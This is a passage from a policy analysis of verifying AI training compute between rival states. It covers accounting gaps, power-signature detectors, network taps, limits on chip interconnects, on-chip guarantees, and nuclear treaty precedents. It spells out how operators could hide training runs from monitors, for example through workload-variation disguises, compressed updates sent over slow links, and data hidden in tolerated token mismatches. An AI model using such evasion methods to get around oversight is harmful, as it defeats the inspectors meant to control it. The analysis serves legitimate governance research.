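At 44% of maximum speed, an H100 performs about 3.8 × 10^19 operations a day. The largest hidden run that fits into the gap is then:

0.9 million chip-days × 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This assumes every error favours the operator. Even so, an inspector who was wrong about only 9% of the site's capacity could miss a run more than three times a 10^25 limit. To enforce that limit, the inspector would have to account for all but 2.6% of the site's capacity, whereas a limit of 10^26 would allow an error of 26%.

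Larger sites need more accurate accounting. The same 9% gap at New Carlisle, with its 820,000 H100-equivalents, could hide about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A hidden run can also continue through several accounting periods, so even at the smaller site the gap would add up to more than 10^26 FLOP within a year.

Baker and colleagues consider measurements from sensors outside the chips most suitable where governments can accept substantial errors. Compute accounting with these sensors is still at the design stage. It may need one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions, or one per rack if inspectors can accept larger errors.

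### Telling training from inference by its power use

Monitoring a data centre's power use could help inspectors tell whether it is being used for training. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use is less regular during inference because customers' questions arrive at different times.

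Three experiments tested how well a classifier can tell what computers are being used for. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around a processor's power cables and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already report. Its test set contained 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated what a single meter for a whole facility would record.

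| Experiment | Readings | Result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo | 10 million a second, at the power cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three of four disguises |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training* | One a second, from the chip itself | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest jobs |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Two or more a second, at the facility's meter | At least 96% of runs caught | At least 87% caught over a day, for the best disguise |

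The accuracy figures for the second experiment come from Kimpson and colleagues' summary of it. Collecting the experiment's readings adds no overhead, while WAVE, a rival method that uses more detailed measurements, makes programs 13 to 54 times slower. But the readings come from the operator's own hardware, so the operator might falsify them. A separate probe or meter avoids that problem.

Kimpson and colleagues' method is the most practical for inspectors, because they could attach a meter to a facility's power supply without opening the servers. The method follows the rhythm of training even when that rhythm speeds up or slows down. In the simulation, it raised false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day at each site. Judging a whole day's readings together reduced this to one false alarm per 1,000 days. Inspectors watching 100 sites would still get one about every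 ten days.

Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But in small-scale tests, a model trained this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. A disguised run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest that fits into the gap in the example, might therefore produce a model no better than one from an efficient run of 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

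That comparison is optimistic, because the simulated training run used 90% of the site's peak power. The hidden run in the example uses only 9% of the chips, so inspectors would probably need a meter on each rack to notice it. The method also looks for steps that last roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A run with ten-second steps, or reinforcement learning with minutes of inference between updates, would fall outside that range. Most importantly, the test used no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle can trigger the detector.

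Another way to check is to monitor network traffic. Devices called taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and a trusted computer could compare it with the declared jobs. Unlike a power meter, a tap could show which job the chips were doing as well as what kind. However, a tap is useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and withholds the key, and monitoring traffic between individual chips would require redesigned hardware. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the taps and the software to analyse their data as open problems.

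### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could make a forbidden training run impractical instead of trying to identify one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group would have fast internal connections but only a very slow link to the outside, with enough capacity for text but not for the updates that chips exchange during training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

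One isolated group could perform only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days at 40% use. The link has to be slow enough to stop groups from working together. A group that produces 200,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits each, needs 3.4 megabits per second to send its answers. Allowing for customers' questions, the limit might be 10 megabits per second. Sending the 200-gigabyte update from the earlier example of distributed training would then take 44 hours.

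With the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, however, the transfer would take only 18 minutes, about as long as 100 ten-second training steps, so transfers could almost keep pace with training if groups exchanged updates only every 100 steps. Averaging the work of more than 200 groups would still waste some of the compute, but improvements in compression since 2024 have made this kind of limit less secure than it seemed when Scher and Thiergart proposed it.

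Inspectors could restore much of the protection by recomputing inference to check that everything leaving a group was a genuine answer. The operator could then hide data only in the few mismatched tokens that inspectors tolerate. If they tolerated 1% mismatches, the hidden channel would carry 34,000 bits a second, and even a compressed update would take nearly four days to send. The combination would work best for data centres that serve text, because images and video need faster links.

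### Guarantees built into the chips

A chip could also report its own work. Baker and colleagues describe a design based on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software would record each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. Inspectors could then add up the certificates instead of estimating activity from power use. In a stricter version, the chip would run only authorised jobs.

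Parts of this already exist. Nvidia and other designers offer Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip processes it and lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Developers have also released software that issues a limited form of these certificates. A complete record that an operator can't suppress is still only a design.

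On-chip guarantees could be more precise than any outside measurement, but their security record is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the circuits are permanent, so removing them means replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

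The chip's designer might also be on the operator's side. A US inspector would have good reason to distrust a certificate from a Huawei chip, just as a Chinese inspector would distrust one from an Nvidia chip. Inspectors could take apart and scan a random sample of chips to compare their circuits with the published design, but making that comparison is an unsolved research problem.

An alternative is to put the guarantee in a separate device. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place a secure processor next to the AI chip to check its memory and control which other chips it can contact. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Because the device doesn't have to be fast at AI calculations, its designers could keep it simple and let both sides examine it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could probably be ready in under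 two years and then be added to existing chips.

### Why several layers are better than one

Baker and colleagues organise these methods, together with some that rely on people, into six layers:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- power meters and other physical sensors, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer is meant to cover the whole problem by itself, from false records to undeclared sites, because a violator can choose the weakest point. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false record but only a 40% chance of catching an undeclared job. An operator that wants to cheat will run an undeclared job, so improving the check on records to 99% would not help inspectors catch it. Adding an independent method with a 50% chance of catching undeclared jobs would raise their chance from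 40% to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

As in the search for secret projects, this holds only if the methods fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same faulty chip, an operator that exploits the fault defeats both, and the chance stays at 40%. A fault in a chip's firmware doesn't affect a separate power meter or prevent a technician from talking. But the layers are not completely independent. Network taps and power meters may both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a compromised cluster could weaken both layers.

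Human sources can also protect the technical layers of monitoring from tampering, because an operator that wants to falsify meter readings or alter a chip needs engineers to do it, and any of them could report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a secret run could involve far fewer people, and the number needed may fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

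### What could be ready, and when

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative propose a scheme that relies mainly on installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a mutually verified data centre to run computations without exposing private information. The mutually verified data centre would do much the same job as a trusted cluster. They think governments could use the scheme to verify compliance with rules on AI development and deployment in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made".

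Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, which makes their estimate more credible. But it is still a forecast about equipment that engineers would have to design, test by attacking, fix and install. Spending at the time was small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

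Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count chips and confirm that no cables connect separate groups of them. If the operator briefly lets them see its code, they can also record each job's power use and train a classifier on correctly labelled examples from that site. Wasil and colleagues add code reviews and audits of training transcripts at the developer's offices.

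Even with access to the site and code, inspectors can't recompute private work without a computer that both sides trust. Every visit or code review also gives them a chance to learn secrets unrelated to the rule they are checking. A government that wanted to start verification within months would have to accept much more of that risk than one that could wait for better equipment.

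## What an agreement between rival states would need

Most existing checks on AI chips are unilateral. The United States, whose companies design the chips, monitors the people who buy and rent them. An agreement between rivals would need mutual verification, in which each government checks the other and has to trust evidence from equipment it did not make alone.

A government with a large enough lead might not need mutual verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls kept the United States ahead and strong cybersecurity stopped rivals from stealing model weights, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term.

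### Checking a customer and checking a rival

A chip feature that works well for unilateral control can be worthless to a rival. For example, an inspector can check the signed replies used to locate a chip only against Nvidia's own list of public keys. That suits the American government, which can demand Nvidia's records. But a Chinese inspector counting chips in Virginia would have to trust that Nvidia hadn't made another 50,000 and left them off the list, because a signature can only show that a listed chip is genuine.

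A remote kill switch would let an exporter punish a violation by disabling chips it had already delivered. But a foreign government could also use the switch to shut down the buyer's data centres during a crisis, so adding one would make a treaty harder to sign even though it would strengthen export controls.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that several countries jointly audit the hardware and software to build confidence that neither contains backdoors. It also suggests that the parties build and guard neutral data centres together. Simple devices, such as a tamper-detecting power meter, should be easier to agree on because both sides can understand the whole design.

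Nuclear inspectors already have routines for checking equipment that either side might have tampered with. Under START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, the host country supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and examined the rest, and the inspectors could test the equipment for sabotage (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors could bring ten identical power meters and let the host choose five to take apart. Nobody can yet check a processor with tens of billions of transistors this way.

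The two governments would also have to agree on who employs the inspectors. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that Chinese and American policy statements differ on the role of bodies like the United Nations. Two rivals can avoid that dispute by inspecting each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did.

### If both sides use the same suppliers

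If China and the United States buy their best chips from the same few companies, the baseline declaration is a list of chips with their serial numbers, owners and locations, which inspectors can check against the suppliers' records. If Nvidia has sold 2 million chips to Chinese customers and China declares 1.8 million, inspectors know to look for the other 200,000.

The check works less well in the other direction. Nvidia is an American company, so China would have to trust that Nvidia's records included every chip in the United States. TSMC's packaging records and the memory makers' sales records would help, since several companies in different countries would have to falsify their records consistently to hide chips. China might still want its own inspectors in the packaging plants, which would be politically very awkward in Taiwan.

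The declaration would probably also need an amnesty for smuggled chips. Their current owners may have broken no Chinese law, but they have little reason to report serial numbers that would lead American investigators to their suppliers.

Inspectors would need the right to visit declared sites and trace any missing chip. By the estimates discussed earlier, 300,000 to a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips might remain uncounted even after a thorough search. Many of these would be hard to use together unless a government collected them.

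The supplier can respond to a violation much more easily than the customer can. The United States could stop deliveries, whereas China's nearest equivalent is to withhold minerals. If the supplier could decide by itself that a violation had occurred, the treaty would give the customer no more security than ordinary export controls do. China could reasonably ask for deliveries to continue until a joint commission had examined the evidence, or for a reserve of chips to use during a dispute. Inspectors would also have to monitor that reserve.

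### If each side makes its own chips

With separate supply chains, neither government can cut the other off, but neither can use the other's purchases to check its declaration. Each would have to declare its chip factories, its packaging plants and everything they had made in the past. Inspectors could then compare the chips they find with a balance:

chips that should exist = starting stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

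Missile treaties offer a precedent for monitoring current production. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed 30 monitors at a time outside some of each other's missile assembly plants, where they checked anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. An AI processor fits in a coat pocket, so monitors at a packaging plant would have to go inside and count processors as they came off the line.

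Past production is harder to establish, because inspectors have to rely on the factory's books, and small errors in those books matter. Take the earlier assumptions about Huawei, with 20,000 wafers a month, 82 dies per wafer, two dies per processor and an average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per processor. One percentage point of yield is then worth:

- 20,000 × 82 × 1% × 12 months ÷ 2 ≈ 98,000 processors a year
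- 98,000 × 0.59 ≈ 58,000 H100-equivalents

A factory that reported a yield of 39% when it had achieved 40% could hide enough dies each year for two simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The hidden dies would also need memory and packaging, so inspectors should compare the wafer records with those of the memory and packaging plants. But if the supply chain is entirely domestic, one government could falsify all three sets of records.

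If China left a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for 2025 and 2026 out of its declaration, it would hide 230,000 processors, or about 135,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the declaration, since their estimates for 2025 alone differ by a factor of four. China would have the same trouble checking an American declaration if the United States and its partners withheld their production records.

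Inspectors would need access to factories and undeclared sites, because chips could be hidden anywhere. If they caught one state cheating, the other state's main response would be to resume the training it had given up. That threat deters cheating only if the other state could still catch up, so early detection matters more than it does when a supplier can stop deliveries.

China's present stock is a mixture. Suppliers' records could account for many of its foreign chips, while Huawei's output would already require factory inspections.

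### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them. They also report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, seal stores and install cameras. They aim for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site.

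Baker found that, in about 50 years, no state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these safeguards. The inspectors may have deterred cheating, and states that wanted a bomb may have sought material elsewhere. The inspectors' first visits to North Korea did reveal that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

A detailed false declaration can help inspectors more than silence because it gives them specific claims to check. Syria, for example, said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the barite's purpose as acid filtration, and Syria halted the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor.

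The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements failed badly at finding undeclared sites. In the most serious case, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991, partly in buildings next to ones inspectors were visiting. Other governments discovered the programme only after defeating Iraq in the Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that inspectors missed under these agreements.

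Negotiators had not designed those agreements to find secret sites, partly because they assumed that intelligence agencies would find such sites and tell the IAEA, and that no government would give inspectors wide access to its territory. After Iraq, the IAEA began using its existing powers to take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors request access to almost any location, with some limits.

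Baker knows of no secret nuclear fuel facility in a state with an Additional Protocol in force. But few such states have wanted a bomb, so this is weak evidence that the protocols work. Each state also had to ratify its own protocol, and many still haven't. The IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with protocols for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

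The United States and the Soviet Union accepted stricter inspections over time. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so the two sides relied on satellites. A 1987 treaty allowed inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START I extended them to long-range ones. American and Soviet scientists also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) credit with helping later agreements. Baker concludes that governments should begin with a limited system for AI whose powers they can easily expand.

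### Where AI chips differ from uranium

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. States already let inspectors work near secret centrifuges, and Russia let Americans count the warheads on its missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than nuclear inspections, for which the IAEA budgeted about $150 million in 2022. His conclusion depends on secure verification features that chips don't yet have. He did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team.

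The comparison with nuclear monitoring is weaker in other respects. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation and leave particles behind, so inspectors can use a swab to detect activity that ended years earlier, but a room that once held a computing cluster has no comparable trace.

Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable threshold, because it depends on physics. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one weapon, although critics think the true amount is several times smaller. No fixed number of chips could be an equivalent threshold for long, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability.

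A state could cheat without moving any chips by carrying out a forbidden training run in a declared data centre. The IAEA plans inspections of nuclear material one, three or twelve months apart, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. A site as large as Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within days, so inspectors visiting monthly would have to rely on logs that the operator couldn't falsify.

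An AI agreement would also differ politically from the NPT, which mainly requires inspections of states that have given up nuclear weapons. It would restrict the countries that lead the field. In that respect, it would be more like the American and Soviet missile treaties, except that private companies own most of the chips and earn money from them.

### Current proposals

The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI. Besides the register described earlier, it would require continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body decided it couldn't rule out forbidden use, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

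This puts the burden of proof on the owner. The IAEA can also report a state because it can't verify compliance, but Baker finds that in practice it waits for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. MIRI's draft is stricter because the institute thinks building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Since most verification methods still need years of research, enforcing such a rule today could mean shutting down much of the world's AI hardware.

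MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests designing new chips that can run AI models but can't train them, as one way to keep more chips in use. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI expects these to be inefficient for training but warns that a determined government might train models on them anyway.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a much lighter system, which it considers technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notice before supplying the compute. This would cover developers who rent from cooperative providers, but a government running a secret project in its own data centre could avoid it by not notifying anyone.

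On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. They did not promise to slow down, but their request weakens the argument that the industry would never tolerate verification, since these companies would have to admit the inspectors.

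*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper that Chinese and Western scholars published in November, discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. The scholars call for research on mechanisms that both countries can trust. They present the work as preparation for talks and say that practical arrangements will need further testing and the involvement of both governments.

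### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The official talks are far less ambitious. They grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced that the summit had produced an AI dialogue, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. In September, both governments confirmed a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

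The incident channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover incident warnings, good practice in testing advanced models and human control of AI. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors, but they don't require either country to prove what its chips are doing.

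After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. This would be a difficult agreement to start with. Harack and colleagues expect severe political barriers to verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons, and counting chips does not show who authorises an attack.

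None of these accounts mentions a commitment to verify training compute. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely while he is president. A narrow bilateral arrangement might be easier for him to accept. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

China has its own reasons for caution. The economist Cui Fan told the state-run Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The same article calls nuclear talks among China, Russia and the United States unfair at this stage, because China has far fewer weapons. Beijing could object in the same way to an AI treaty that froze each country's stock of chips.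 An equal limit on the size of training runs would avoid that problem.

### Doubts about feasibility and desirability

Experts disagree about whether chips could verify their own use well enough for rival states to rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Part of the disagreement may be about how good verification has to be, which depends on what a state could gain by cheating.

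A simple model shows why. Suppose that a state gains B if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. If the state cares only about its expected gain, cheating doesn't pay when:

q ≥ B ÷ (B + L)

If a state would gain as much from a successful violation as it would lose from the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the loss, inspectors need a 95% chance. War on the Rocks similarly argues that an agreement to declare large training runs in advance is plausible if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be decisive, both sides have a strong reason to hide their work, and there may be no realistic penalty that would deter them.

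Others object to what effective verification would involve. The UN brief acknowledges that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. Some governments may also regard inspections as interference in their domestic affairs. In a war, a central register would be a useful list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union did share the locations of their nuclear missile bases, but both already had satellites that could find many of them.

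The effect on privacy depends mainly on the threshold for inspection. MIRI's draft sets it at 16 H100s, or two servers, so inspectors could end up in universities and small companies as well as the largest data centres. MIRI responds that governments already monitor private commercial facilities continuously in other industries. But unlike nuclear inspectors, who measure uranium, AI inspectors might check computing jobs that contain private messages or political research. A government could also keep using the monitoring equipment to watch its own citizens after the treaty ended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters, which would reduce both risks but leave more room for small secret projects.

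Countries with few chips worry instead that an agreement could put rich states in charge of everyone else's computing. Under the UN brief's version of a licensing system, providers could supply large-scale compute only to certified developers from participating countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers an inspection agency made up of US allies, without China, more likely than one that includes all the leading states. It suggests using export controls on chips to encourage countries to join. A Brazilian developer might then have to accept rules that Brazil had no part in writing, or lose access to advanced chips.

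The nuclear negotiations nearly failed over similar worries. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The AI equivalent would be to inspect American and Chinese data centres under the same rules as those in countries such as Brazil. Governments could also make membership more attractive by guaranteeing compliant countries a supply of chips or rented compute, though the countries that make the chips could still break that promise.
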